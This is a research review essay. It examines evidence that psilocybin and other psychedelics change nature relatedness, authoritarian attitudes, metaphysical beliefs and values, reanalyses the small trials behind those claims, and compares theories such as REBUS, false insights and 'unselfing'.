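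Interviews give a better idea of how such changes might fit together. Finnish users interviewed for *From Science to Pleasure* described realising that "all is one", appreciating living things more and moving towards a more sustainable way of life. After taking mushrooms, one man had lain down among violets and felt them breathing around him. In these accounts, a belief about unity and a concern for nature seem to have arrived together. However, the interviews were about how people justify using psychedelics, so users may have emphasised a greener life because it is a respectable reason for taking an illegal drug.

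In *Catalysing transformational change through compound nature connectedness interventions*, Pritchard, Tovey and colleagues (2025) consider the evidence overwhelming that people behave in greener ways when they see nature as valuable in itself. A large and lasting rise in nature relatedness might therefore change behaviour. It is less clear that a rise of about a tenth of a point would, and none of these studies compared people's energy bills or travel before and after a dose.

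### The claim that psychedelics reduce authoritarianism

The evidence for the political claim comes from the survey by Nour and colleagues and from the same seven patients. On the five-item authoritarianism scale, which also runs from 1 to 5, the patients' average fell from 2.89 to 2.43 a week after the second dose. In *Psychedelic mushrooms reduce authoritarianism and boost nature relatedness, experimental study suggests*, Dolan (2018) presented this as the first experimental evidence of a lasting change. But the researchers did not assign anyone to treatment at random, and everyone knew who was receiving psilocybin.

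Lyons and Carhart-Harris wrote that inferring a causal effect would be premature. They had so few patients because they added the two questionnaires late in a larger trial. They also used one-tailed tests for changes within each group. The table gives the published values for the patients and the usual two-tailed equivalents.

| Outcome | Patients | Average before → after | *t* | One-tailed *p* | Two-tailed *p* |
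|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature relatedness, 1 week | 7 | 3.67 → 4.14 | 4.24 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Nature relatedness, 7–12 months | 6 | 3.67 → 4.12 | 2.71 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Authoritarianism, 1 week | 7 | 2.89 → 2.43 | 2.12 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Authoritarianism, 7–12 months | 6 | 2.89 → 2.27 | 1.81 | 0.065 | 0.13 |

With seven patients, and so six degrees of freedom, the test statistic *t* must exceed 1.94 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test, or 2.45 in a two-tailed test. The result for nature relatedness is significant in both tests. The fall in authoritarianism (*t* = 2.12) is significant only in the one-tailed test, and its published 95 percent confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.99) includes zero.

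Comparing the patients with the untreated healthy group weakens the result further. The patients' scores fell by 0.46 points and the healthy group's by 0.09. The published statistics imply standard errors of about 0.22 and 0.14 for these changes, so the difference of 0.37 has a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.14²), or about 0.26, and is well short of statistical significance.

### Three larger studies

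Lyons and Carhart-Harris later worked with Simonsson and colleagues on three larger studies that measured authoritarian attitudes with the same five statements. They found no significant change in any of the three.

The first was a survey of 629 people who planned to take a psychedelic on their own initiative, most of whom dropped out. The average score fell from 1.87 to 1.79. About half of this small fall seems to be due to higher scorers dropping out, because the researchers estimated that individuals' scores fell by only about 0.04.

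In the second study, 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic received 1 mg of psilocybin and then 25 mg four weeks later. Their average score was 2.09 just before the full dose, 1.92 two weeks after it and 1.96 after four weeks. The drop is in the direction expected from the pilot. But the average had also moved by about a tenth of a point after the 1 mg dose, from 2.11 to 2.22 and then back to 2.09, so a change of this size may be mostly noise.

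The third was the randomised trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram in 59 depressed patients, whose metaphysical beliefs and openness other researchers had studied. After six weeks, authoritarianism had fallen by 0.03 points with psilocybin and by 0.06 with escitalopram.

The main reason for caution about these results is the floor effect. Participants in all three studies started with lower scores than the pilot patients, so their scores had less room to fall. One way to allow for this is to assume that psilocybin reduces each person's authoritarianism by the same proportion. The pilot patients' average score fell from 1.89 to 1.43 points above the bottom of the scale, a reduction of 24 percent. The table compares the fall that a 24 percent reduction would produce in each later study with the fall observed.

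| Group | Starting average | Fall implied by the pilot | Estimated fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 4 weeks | 1.87 | 0.21 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Volunteers, 4 weeks after 25 mg | 2.09 | 0.27 | 0.13 (−0.09 to 0.36) |
| Patients on psilocybin, 6 weeks | 2.24 | 0.30 | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) |

The survey and the patient trial are incompatible with a proportional fall as large as the one in the pilot. The study of volunteers is compatible with a fall of that size, so it is better described as inconclusive than as evidence against an effect. The scale is also fairly crude, with an internal consistency of only 0.62 to 0.70 at the start of the studies, which makes small changes harder to detect.

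Psilocybin could still affect people with strongly authoritarian views, whom none of the studies specifically recruited. It might also affect political attitudes that the five statements don't cover, such as hostility to people who vote for another party. Simonsson acknowledges that the three studies were not originally designed to answer this question, but he told Dolan (2026), in *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes*, that the evidence is "not compelling that psychedelics shift authoritarian attitudes in any consistent direction".

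### No fixed political direction

Pace and Devenot argued in 2021 that psychedelics don't shift political attitudes in a consistent direction. They call psychedelics "politically pluripotent", a term that recalls stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. In their view, any experience that shakes a person's basic worldview can change their politics, and the direction depends on what the person brings to the experience and on the people and ideas around them.

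They first cite users who don't fit the progressive stereotype. Hofmann held private LSD sessions with the writer Ernst Jünger, who had served as a German officer and censor in occupied France. The anthropologist Nicholas Langlitz recalls that the classmate who gave him his first LSD later represented the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in a state parliament. The investigative group Bellingcat examined 75 neo-Nazis' online accounts of their radicalisation, and four of the 75 described an LSD experience as fundamental.

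One of the neo-Nazis, who called himself Europa, had watched documentaries about Hitler with his father every day as a child. As an adult he watched them again, along with Hitler's speeches, while taking LSD. By his account, this convinced him to start "researching" Nazism, and he eventually became an activist. His case fits the idea that the drug amplifies the context in which it is taken, though he had chosen that context because he was already interested.

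Such cases show that an authoritarian outcome is possible, so psychedelics don't always make people less authoritarian. They don't refute the claim that psychedelics have this effect on average, just as long-lived smokers don't show that smoking is harmless. Bellingcat's figure doesn't show the average effect either, because the 75 would not include anyone whom LSD had turned away from Nazism. Simonsson's studies are better evidence on the average effect.

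Pace and Devenot also propose a mechanism. They cite an experiment in which LSD strengthened the effect of suggestions, such as that an arm was getting heavier or that water tasted especially refreshing. Someone in that state might also be more receptive to political ideas. This is an extrapolation, since accepting that an arm feels heavy for a minute is very different from adopting an ideology for years. Timmermann's group found a link between belief change and feeling in step with other participants, which gives the proposal some further support, but that study was about metaphysical beliefs.

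Even a real increase in nature relatedness need not make anyone more liberal. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* quotes Ernst Lehmann, a Nazi professor of botany, who described striving for connectedness with the totality of life as the true essence of National Socialist thought. The ecofeminist Marti Kheel wrote about three men who described a sense of self that included the natural world, and who expressed it by hunting. A conservationist might share their belief in unity with nature but conclude that the animals should live. The belief does not determine how much an individual animal matters or whether some people should rule others.

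Pace and Devenot make a similar point about the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who wonders whether psychedelics make people more sociable by strengthening an inbuilt "reciprocal ethic". On their reading, Peterson thinks this ethic holds a good hierarchy together, so the experience of interconnection supports his belief in hierarchy.

Simonsson and colleagues consider the context-amplifier view a possible explanation for their results. But it could explain almost any result, including a fall in authoritarianism, a rise, or no average change because people moved in opposite directions. Testing it requires data on people's surroundings, and Simonsson's group collected none on facilitators' political views or on what participants read and watched.

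Their trial allows a rough check of whether psilocybin pushed different patients in different directions. If it did, changes should have varied more among patients on psilocybin than among those on escitalopram, even with an average near zero. The standard deviations of the changes were 0.44 for psilocybin and 0.37 for escitalopram, so the ratio of variances was (0.44/0.37)², or about 1.4. With groups of this size, the ratio would have to be about 2.1 to be statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no clear sign that patients moved in opposite directions, but they were all in the same trial and had similar psychological support, so their surroundings may not have differed enough to produce this effect.

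## How one dose could change beliefs and values together

Suppose someone who has taken psilocybin now thinks plants are probably conscious and also cares more about them. The new belief may have produced the concern. Or an overwhelming feeling during the session may have made plants seem important and the idea of plant consciousness seem true. The drug may also have weakened the person's assumptions in general, making both beliefs and values easier to revise. Finally, the person may have changed in only one way, by coming to see plants as things that matter, which the questionnaires recorded as two changes.

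These explanations lead to different predictions about whether beliefs or values change first, how closely the two changes correlate across people, and which people should show only one of them.

### A new belief with the same underlying value

The simplest explanation needs no change in basic values. Imagine a person who cares about a thing only if it is conscious. Their concern for it is then the probability that it is conscious multiplied by a fixed weight, which is how much it would matter if it were:

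concern = *p* × *w*.

If a person gives conscious things a weight of 10 and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that plants are conscious, their concern for plants is 2. If a psychedelic session raises that probability to 50 percent, their concern rises to 5. The person may now step around seedlings and would score higher on a questionnaire about nature, but they still hold the same value, that conscious things matter.

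The weight could change as well. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the weight from 10 to 12, concern rises from 2 to 6. The new belief alone would add 3 points (0.3 × 10), and the new weight alone would add 0.4 (0.2 × 2). The remaining 0.6 (0.3 × 2) arises only because both changed. To distinguish a change in belief from a change in weight, researchers could ask people before and after a dose how much plants would matter if they were conscious. If only the belief has changed, the answer should stay the same.

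If this explanation is right, the belief must change before the concern or at the same time. A new belief about insects should also increase concern only for insects, and only among people who give weight to consciousness. Someone who thinks only humans matter could become convinced that ants have experiences and still not care about them.

Some evidence fits this explanation. In the study by Nayak and colleagues, people attributed more consciousness to insects and plants after taking psilocybin. A 2022 survey by Pöllänen and colleagues, cited by Kähönen, linked psychedelic use to greater solidarity with animals and less speciesism, the view that an animal's species makes its interests count for less. But the survey asked about lifetime drug use, so it can't show whether beliefs about animals changed before concern for them did, or whether the drugs changed either.

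The most durable change that Calder and colleagues found was the increased importance of family. New beliefs about consciousness explain this poorly, because almost everyone already believes that their relatives are conscious. Some other belief might be responsible, such as a more vivid awareness that those relatives will die one day, but nobody has measured this.

A new belief can also make people care less. People who conclude that the world is an illusion have less reason to protect anything in it. Emine, the interviewee who saw no point in showering because everyone dies, seems to have reasoned similarly.

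Mystical beliefs are harder to separate from values. Jylkkä and colleagues, following the philosopher Walter Stace, summarise the core of a mystical-type experience as the thesis that reality is fundamentally one, lies beyond what we perceive, and is in some sense conscious and sacred. They suggest that people who can fit this insight into their worldview may keep the benefits of the experience for longer. Calling something sacred already implies how people should treat it, so someone who accepts the whole thesis has adopted a value along with a factual belief. It would be misleading to say that the belief came first and the value followed.

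### When a feeling makes an idea seem true

A feeling might instead come first and change both beliefs and values. Someone who feels intense love for a forest may care about it for weeks afterwards and may also accept whatever idea makes sense of the feeling, such as that the forest has a mind.

In *Do psychedelics change beliefs?*, McGovern and three co-authors offer a general account of this kind. They argue that psychedelics may change how much people's feelings, and other people's suggestions, influence what they believe, rather than create beliefs from nothing.

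Experiments on sober people show that a feeling of insight can make an unrelated claim more convincing. Laukkonen and colleagues showed participants statements with one scrambled word, such as "lobsters" in a claim that lobsters can learn to understand spoken commands. Participants who had an "aha" moment while solving the anagram believed the statement more than those who didn't. The effect also occurred with statements about worldviews, such as "there is no free will." Unscrambling a word provides no evidence about lobsters or free will, so people must have mistaken the satisfaction of solving the puzzle for a sign that the statement was true.

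McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*, review these experiments and propose a four-step explanation of how psychedelics might have a similar effect:

1. By activating the serotonin 2A receptor, the drug weakens the brain's existing expectations.
2. Unusual perceptions and ideas then arise more easily.
3. Dopamine, another chemical messenger, increases confidence in some of these ideas, so that they feel like insights.
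4. The person favours the ideas that feel most certain, and these become lasting beliefs.

People may later remember how certain they felt about a belief but little of what led them to it, which would make it hard to revise. One brain-imaging result suggests that people on a psychedelic can feel insightful without having good ideas. According to McGovern and colleagues, larger drops in connectivity within the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in thinking about oneself, predicted more reported insight but less originality on an objective measure.

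The role of dopamine is still a hypothesis. McGovern and colleagues propose testing it by checking whether people with stronger signs of dopamine activity report more insights and trust them more. They also predict that people will have more false insights on a psychedelic than when sober, which researchers could test with anagrams.

The theory is about beliefs, but it could easily apply to values. If an irrelevant feeling of insight can make a claim about lobsters more convincing, it could do the same for "my career doesn't matter". *Psychedelics and Consciousness* notes that what people perceive in the psychedelic state often feels "more real" than ordinary experience. Someone might come away with a new theory of reality and a new priority because both seemed obvious in that state.

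### Where the ideas come from

Other people often supply the idea a person becomes certain of, since the feeling of certainty doesn't determine it. The suggestions in a ceremony are much richer than the one about heavy arms in the LSD experiment. A leader may teach both that the forest has a spirit and that people owe it respect. Participants could then adopt the belief and the value together even if neither caused the other. A ceremony that taught only that the forest has a spirit should mainly change beliefs.

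*Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* examines the ritual use of psychedelics and concludes that the drugs strongly support the transmission of beliefs by making people more suggestible. But it rejects the comparison with brainwashing made by some European authorities and anti-cult groups. Participants reflect on what they hear and are often ambivalent about it, and their new beliefs can be unstable. Suggestion should therefore leave many people accepting some of what the group teaches and doubting the rest.

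People with well-developed views may be harder to influence. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes a survey of philosophy professors as a possible exception to the link between psychedelic use and less materialist beliefs. If feelings mostly settle questions that people have not thought much about, professional philosophers should be among those whose values change while their metaphysical beliefs stay the same.

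### Whether the feeling has to be good

Blaise (2026), in *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, argues that loosened beliefs can't by themselves explain why psychedelic therapy helps people. A patient whose view of herself has become less fixed could come to see herself as worse than she had thought. If therapy worked only by revising beliefs or expanding awareness, as some theories hold, it could increase distress as easily as relieve it, yet most published results are positive. Blaise attributes these results to the fact that psychedelic experiences usually feel good, and considers positive feeling necessary but not sufficient for therapeutic benefit.

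Blaise supports this with a pilot study of smokers, 80 percent of whom were abstinent six months after treatment with psilocybin and cognitive behavioural therapy. Those who quit had stronger mystical-type experiences than those who did not, but the drug's effects were similarly intense overall in both groups, which suggests that the kind of experience matters. The result doesn't show that positive feeling in particular matters, because mystical-type experiences also include a sense of unity and apparent insight.

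Blaise's argument is also about benefit, but people can change a great deal without feeling good. For example, Adrienne, the dominatrix who became a Buddhist nun, had an extremely difficult psilocybin experience. Other processes might change people's outlook, and positive feelings might explain why most people welcome the change.

If feeling causes both changes, people with stronger feelings should change more in both their beliefs and their values. For example, if strength of feeling correlates at 0.5 with each change, and nothing else connects them, the two changes will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. That correlation should disappear once researchers account for strength of feeling.

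Existing results only partly fit this. Blissful feelings of unity predicted reported life changes in Kerr-Gaffney's trial, but stronger mystical-type experiences did not predict larger changes in metaphysical belief. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* (2022) describes a link between belief change and the quality of the experience, but in a survey of people looking back on it. Feelings may therefore affect people's stated values more than their metaphysical beliefs. The comparison is only suggestive, since different people answered different questionnaires.

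### Relaxed beliefs under psychedelics

The best-known theory of a common cause is REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". Robin Carhart-Harris and the neuroscientist Karl Friston set it out in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019). They start from the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. An existing expectation is called a prior. The difference between the predicted and actual input is called a prediction error, and the brain can reduce it by revising the prior.

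How far the prior moves depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to the prior and to the evidence. In the simplest case, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (prior precision × prior + evidence precision × evidence) / (prior precision + evidence precision).

Suppose the prior is 0 and the evidence points to 10 with a precision of 1. If the prior has a precision of 9, the new estimate is (9 × 0 + 1 × 10)/10, or 1. If a drug cuts the prior's precision to 1, the same evidence moves the estimate to (1 × 0 + 1 × 10)/2, or 5. *Consciousness in active inference* describes this effect as a higher learning rate, which in this example rises from 1/10 to 1/2.

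Carhart-Harris and Friston use this idea to explain why people on psychedelics often see walls "breathe". Visual signals are noisy, but a strong expectation that walls stay still normally keeps the noise from looking like movement. When that expectation weakens, the person sees the wall move. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy for functional neurological disorders* gives another example, the hollow-mask illusion. The inside of a mask normally looks like a face that sticks out, because people expect faces to stick out. Some people on psychedelics reportedly stop seeing the illusion, so weakening an expectation can make perception either more or less accurate.

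The theory applies the same principle to abstract assumptions about oneself and the world. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* gives the example of a cancer patient who assumes "I must keep working to be valued" and leaves a session thinking "I am worthy whether or not I'm working". The patient has revised a belief about what makes a person worthy and may now spend their time differently.

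A temporary loosening can have lasting effects. Suppose that, after the drug wears off, the prior's precision returns to 9 and stays there, but the prior is now centered on the new estimate of 5. If each ordinary day then brings evidence of 0 with a precision of 1, the estimate falls to 4.5 after one day and takes 16 days to drop below 1. The new view persists for a while even if everyday evidence keeps contradicting it, and much longer if everyday life provides little evidence either way, as is the case for most metaphysical beliefs.

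### What loosening alone would not explain

If the priors for beliefs and values both loosen, both become easier to change, but loosening alone doesn't change them. In the example, evidence of 0 would have left the estimate at 0 whatever the precision. If a session provides plenty of apparent evidence about the nature of consciousness but none that bears on what the person cares about, only their beliefs should change.

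This affects the correlations that researchers should expect. Let *k* be a person's learning rate during the session, and let *e*<sub>B</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> be the distances between their priors and the evidence they meet about a belief and a value. The two changes are then *k* × *e*<sub>B</sub> and *k* × *e*<sub>V</sub>. If *k* and the two distances vary independently across people,

Cov(*k e*<sub>B</sub>, *k e*<sub>V</sub>) = Var(*k*) × E[*e*<sub>B</sub>] × E[*e*<sub>V</sub>],

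where E means the average across people. If the evidence pushes people's beliefs up as often as down, E[*e*<sub>B</sub>] is zero, and so is the covariance. The sizes of the changes would still correlate, because people whose priors loosened more would tend to change more in both respects. To test for a common loosening, researchers should therefore compare how far people moved as well as the directions in which they moved.

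The changes in metaphysical belief are hard to explain if psychedelics only loosen beliefs. In that case, materialists and dualists should both move towards having no firm view. Timmermann and colleagues found some movement of this kind, but the average shift was away from physicalism and, for a time, towards fatalism. Defenders of REBUS can answer that the experience, or the people present, supplied evidence that pushed beliefs in one direction. That is plausible, but then something other than the loosening determines the direction of change.

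Some beliefs may also grow stronger under the drug. Safron and co-authors propose a companion model called SEBUS, for "strengthened beliefs under psychedelics". They point to illusions, delusions and people's intense realisation of their own priorities in life. The two models together cover more cases than REBUS alone, but they are harder to refute because they allow confidence to rise or fall. To test them, researchers would have to specify in advance which beliefs will weaken and which will strengthen.

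### How preferences can be priors too

REBUS belongs to a wider theory called active inference, which treats preferences as expectations that an animal acts to fulfil. An animal that needs to be warm has a prior expectation that it will be warm. When it is cold, it can make this come true by moving into the sun, much as the handshaking robot forces the handshake to match its expectation.

Standard mathematical models of active inference store beliefs and values in different parameters, even though this account seems to remove the difference between them and so to explain how a drug that loosens priors could affect both. One set of parameters describes how the world works, including what each action is likely to lead to, and another describes which outcomes the agent prefers. The agent compares the outcomes it predicts for each action with those it prefers, and favours the action with the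 smallest mismatch.

Consider an agent that believes it will be warm with a probability of 0.9 if it stays indoors and 0.2 if it goes out. It prefers warmth, and the model expresses this as an expected probability of 0.9 for being warm. The usual measure of mismatch is the sum, over both outcomes, of

predicted probability × ln(predicted probability / preferred probability).

This gives 0 for staying in and about 1.36 for going out, so the agent stays in. If a programmer swaps the preference, so that the agent expects warmth with a probability of only 0.1, the mismatch becomes about 1.76 for staying in and 0.04 for going out. The agent now goes out, although its beliefs about where it will be warm are exactly the same. (The full theory adds a term for uncertainty about the state of the world, which does not depend on the preferences.)

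A drug could loosen both sets of parameters at once, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Loosening a preference also wouldn't replace it with another. If the agent's expected probability of being warm fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent would become nearly indifferent to temperature but wouldn't start to care about something else. REBUS can therefore explain why people's old priorities might weaken, but it needs a further process to explain why nature or family should replace them.

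### Evidence that beliefs relax

In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) tested the psychological side of the theory with 11 healthy volunteers. The volunteers named some of their positive and negative beliefs about themselves and another person, then rated their confidence in each before taking psilocybin, four hours after and four weeks later. Everyone received 1 mg first and 25 mg a month later. Researchers use this fixed order because the effects of a high dose might last into the next session, as Lyons (2026) explains for a study with the same dosing.

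Average confidence in negative beliefs about the self fell from 72 before the 25 mg dose to 57 four hours after it and 50 after four weeks. It hardly changed after 1 mg. The four-week fall was statistically significant, but the four-hour fall was not, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 35. According to REBUS, beliefs relax during the session, which allows people to revise them later. The results show the later revision more clearly than the relaxation during the session.

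Confidence in positive beliefs about the self fell from 84 to 76 during the session, though not significantly, and then rose to 89. Confidence in positive beliefs about the other person stayed near 97 on the day of the session. Zeifman and colleagues take this as a sign that relaxation does not extend to all beliefs. They also note that nobody directed the volunteers' attention to the other person during the session, so those beliefs may not have come to mind.

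Volunteers who lost more confidence in their negative self-beliefs over four weeks also had larger gains in well-being, with a correlation of 0.87. With 11 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.97. Zeifman and colleagues conclude that the change in belief mediates psilocybin's benefits, but a correlation in such a small group can't show which change caused the other. The two measures also overlap, since someone who no longer feels like a failure will usually report greater well-being for that reason alone.

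Volunteers whose confidence fell more on the day of the dose also had more irregular brain activity an hour after taking it (a correlation of 0.84 in ten people). REBUS predicts this, because Carhart-Harris and Friston treat irregularity, or entropy, in brain signals as a sign that priors have loosened. But Zeifman and colleagues did not report on the volunteers' values, so their study can support relaxed priors as a cause of changed beliefs about the self, but not as a common cause of changes in beliefs and values.

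### Order beneath the apparent disorder

Brain imaging supports REBUS more than psychological tests do. *Pivotal mental states* describes brain-wave recordings from people who had taken DMT. As the experience began, waves travelling from higher brain regions towards sensory ones gave way to waves travelling in the opposite direction, which is consistent with expectations losing influence over incoming signals. McGill University's *How psychedelic drugs change the brain* describes an analysis of more than 500 scans from 267 people in 11 datasets, in which several psychedelics weakened the brain's usual hierarchy.

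Many earlier studies described the psychedelic state as disordered. In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (2024), researchers scanned volunteers about 18 times each and found that psilocybin changed the connections between brain regions more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate. Regions that normally work together became less synchronised. The disruption was smaller when volunteers performed a perceptual task, so the state depended partly on what they were doing.

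In August 2026, Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues reported in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* that some of this apparent disorder is organised. They gave 19 mg of psilocybin to each of 62 adults who had never had a psychedelic experience. In a scanner, the participants rested, followed a guided meditation, listened to music and watched a silent film of moving clouds, as they had in an earlier session without the drug.

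Averaged over time, the participants' brain networks were less distinct from one another under psilocybin, as in earlier studies. The researchers then used machine learning to turn each person's activity in 332 brain regions into a path through a three-dimensional space. A second program classified each point on the path as resting, meditating, listening or watching. In six participants analysed more closely, it was right about 62 percent of the time without psilocybin and 98 percent with it. If psilocybin had only added random noise, the four conditions would have been harder to tell apart.

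The program was also more accurate for people who had stronger mystical-type experiences (*r* = 0.64). Stoliker and colleagues call the associated feeling "embeddedness", a sense of being continuous with one's surroundings. One participant described melding with the scanner, the floor and the air. The program's accuracy also predicted how much people's mindset had changed the next day (*r* = 0.40). The time-averaged measure of how distinct the networks were predicted neither the strength of the mystical-type experiences nor the change in mindset.

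This could help explain why the setting matters so much. If brain activity follows the surroundings more closely under psilocybin, a forest, a therapist or a political speech could each influence a person more than usual. Nico Dosenbach, a neurologist who was not involved in the study, calls such sensitivity "a double-edged sword" in Parshall's *How psilocybin alters consciousness to create a sense of 'oneness'*. The finding is compatible with REBUS, since weaker priors would allow current experience to have more influence. But it counts against the simpler idea that the drug works by making the brain more random.

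These findings call for caution because everyone knew they were getting psilocybin, there was no placebo, and the four conditions always came in the same order. If a person's brain activity drifts steadily as the drug takes hold, a program could learn to distinguish early from late parts of the scan rather than rest from film. Stoliker and colleagues answer that the rest condition already formed a tight cluster before any effect of order could build up. But steady drift could also make the first eight minutes resemble one another more than they resemble later periods. Varying the order of the conditions would be a better test.

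A month after the dose, participants felt closer to nature (*d* = 0.26), were more accepting of death (*d* = 0.49) and found more meaning in their lives (*d* = 0.51). These increases resemble a joint change in outlook and values, but there was no control group, so they could partly reflect expectation. The next-day measure combined connection to nature and other people with patience and inner peace, so it doesn't separate beliefs from values either. Scores on that measure correlated with bliss and related states (0.52 to 0.60) but hardly at all with anxiety, which is some evidence for Blaise's view. However, they correlated most strongly with feeling insightful (0.65).

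### Seeing that something matters

The remaining explanation treats the two changes as one, so it doesn't need a process that connects a belief to a value. Kähönen develops it from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of "unselfing", her word for moments when people stop attending to themselves and see what is in front of them. In her best-known example, she is looking out of a window, anxious and brooding over some injury to her pride, when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks only of the kestrel, and when she goes back to her worries, they seem less important.

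Kähönen explains this in terms of salience, meaning how important something seems at a given moment. People's own status and problems usually seem very important to them, which biases their judgement of what matters. Psychedelics can reduce this self-concern for some hours, leaving more attention for other people, animals or works of art. According to Kähönen, such experiences can then cause a lasting shift in people's values towards what Schwartz calls self-transcendence, or care for others and for nature.

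The evidence Kähönen reviews mostly points in this direction, including findings of greater concern for others and less interest in financial success. But many of the studies are surveys of past drug use or rely on people's own judgement of how they have changed. Losing the sense of self is probably not enough on its own, since anxious ego dissolution did not predict reported change in Kerr-Gaffney's trial. Perhaps people must also attend to something else, as Murdoch did with the kestrel, instead of being frightened by the loss.

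In *Epiphanies and aspirations* (2024), Kähönen describes a personal value as a fusion of beliefs and affective tendencies. Someone who values a forest judges that it is good, reacts emotionally when loggers arrive, and has some motive to protect it. If that is what a value is, suddenly seeing the forest's worth changes the judgement, the feeling and the motive together, and it would be a mistake to ask whether the belief or the concern came first.

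This explanation works much better for beliefs about what matters than for beliefs about what exists. People can be struck by the worth of a forest without changing their minds about whether consciousness is physical. The explanation therefore predicts that judging that something matters will correlate very closely with caring about it. It predicts no particular correlation between caring and metaphysical beliefs, so materialists should be just as capable of unselfing as anyone else.

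A close correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because the two questions might measure the same thing. Kähönen also allows that a value can become "stale", so that a person still endorses it but no longer feels moved by it. Patients with terminal cancer in one study said that during a psilocybin session they had "remembered" what was most important to them. The idea of stale values is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test. A change in judgement and concern together would support the claim that they are fused, but a change in concern alone could also be made to fit, by assuming that the judgement had been stale.

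Kähönen's view allows that these experiences can be mistaken. The neo-Nazi Europa presumably also felt that LSD had shown him something important, and Kähönen would say that Europa misperceived what has value. If strong feelings simply make ideas seem true, then nothing unusual happened to Europa, and the feeling made the ideas he had chosen to surround himself with more convincing. Questionnaires can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because people who perceive value correctly and people who only think they do will give the same answers.

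The experience is also only the first of two stages in Kähönen's account. The second is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, a long effort to become someone who fully appreciates a value. Ben Goldsmith, a financier who became an environmental activist, said that ayahuasca had left him with an enduring desire to devote his life to environmental causes. Kähönen notes that Goldsmith brought a history to the experience, and that the drug can't account for the years of effort that follow it. The need for this second stage could explain why most of the value ratings in the survey by Calder and colleagues were no longer clearly raised after four weeks. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same dose and randomly assign half to a programme of regular practice, such as volunteering or time outdoors.

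### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation may be correct, even for the same person. McGovern's group combines two of them in a theory that loosened expectations let new ideas arise and a feeling of certainty then selects among them. A person might also feel during a session that animals matter, conclude from this that insects are conscious, and later extend an old concern about suffering to them.

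A single survey weeks after the dose can't reveal such a sequence. Researchers would have to ask participants about their beliefs, feelings and priorities separately, within hours of the dose and several times afterwards. They would also have to ask how much something would matter to participants if a given belief about it were true. Zeifman and colleagues showed that volunteers can rate their beliefs four hours after a full dose, so at least the early part of such a study is practical. The table lists the results that each explanation predicts.

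| Explanation | Order | Correlation across people | Who changes in only one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new belief applies an old value | The belief changes first, or at the same time | Each belief correlates with the specific concern it supports, more strongly among people who give the subject similar weight | People who give the subject no weight change only their belief |
| A feeling changes both | The feeling comes first, and beliefs that make sense of it follow | Both changes depend on the strength and tone of the feeling, and little correlation remains after accounting for it | People with firm or well-developed views change only what they care about |
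| Loosened priors make both easier to change | Loosening comes first, and then either can change | The sizes of the changes correlate, but their directions do so only if the evidence tends to push people the same way | People whose session bears on only one of the two change only that one |
| The person sees that something matters | Judgement and concern change together | Judging that a thing matters correlates closely with caring about it, but metaphysical beliefs need not correlate with either | Nobody at first, though people who don't act on the experience may later keep the judgement and lose the concern |

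## Whether the two changes come apart in the same people

If a drug raises a group's average scores for both beliefs and values, the averages can't show whether the same people changed in both ways. The table gives invented changes in score for two groups of four people.

| Participant | Group A: belief | Group A: value | Group B: belief | Group B: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
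| 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If a paper reports only the average changes in beliefs and values, readers can't tell whether the same people changed in both ways. For example, in a hypothetical group A of four people, two change only their beliefs and two change only their values. In group B, also of four people, two change both and two change neither. If all the changes are the same size, the two groups have identical averages, but the correlation between the two changes is −1 in group A and +1 in group B.

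If 80 percent of a group changed their beliefs and 70 percent changed their values, some people must have changed both. But most of the average shifts in psychedelic studies are small or medium, so they don't guarantee that anyone changed both.

Counting the people who seem to have changed in only one way can also mislead, because questionnaires are noisy. Suppose everyone's belief and value scores truly rise by one point, but each measured change includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. About 16 percent of people will then show no rise in belief, and about 16 percent will show no rise in value. About 27 percent will appear to have changed in only one way, even though everyone changed in both.

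### Several papers from one trial

Timmermann et al., Simonsson et al. and Weiss et al. all used data from the same trial of psilocybin and escitalopram, so their results on metaphysical beliefs, authoritarianism and personality can be compared in the same 59 patients. *The Watts Connectedness Scale* also uses data from this trial but leaves out seven patients, four of whom had stopped taking escitalopram.

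The table compares the changes after six weeks. They are in points on each scale, except for the effect sizes in the first row.

| Measure | Psilocybin | Escitalopram | Difference between the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physicalist beliefs | *d* = 0.45 | *d* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.041 (one-tailed) |
| Authoritarianism | −0.03 | −0.06 | *p* = 0.74 |
| Openness | +0.23 | +0.28 | Not significant |
| Agreeableness | +0.47 | +0.26 | Not significant |
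| Absorption | +0.32 | +0.09 | *p* = 0.037 |

Absorption is a tendency to become immersed in sensations and imagination. Weiss's group set a stricter threshold of 0.01 for outcomes they had made no prediction about, so they did not count the difference in absorption as significant. The difference may still be a clue, because people who score highly on absorption tend to hold paranormal beliefs. The two clearest signs of a difference between the drugs therefore concern worldview or a trait linked to it, while the measures closer to values show no difference.

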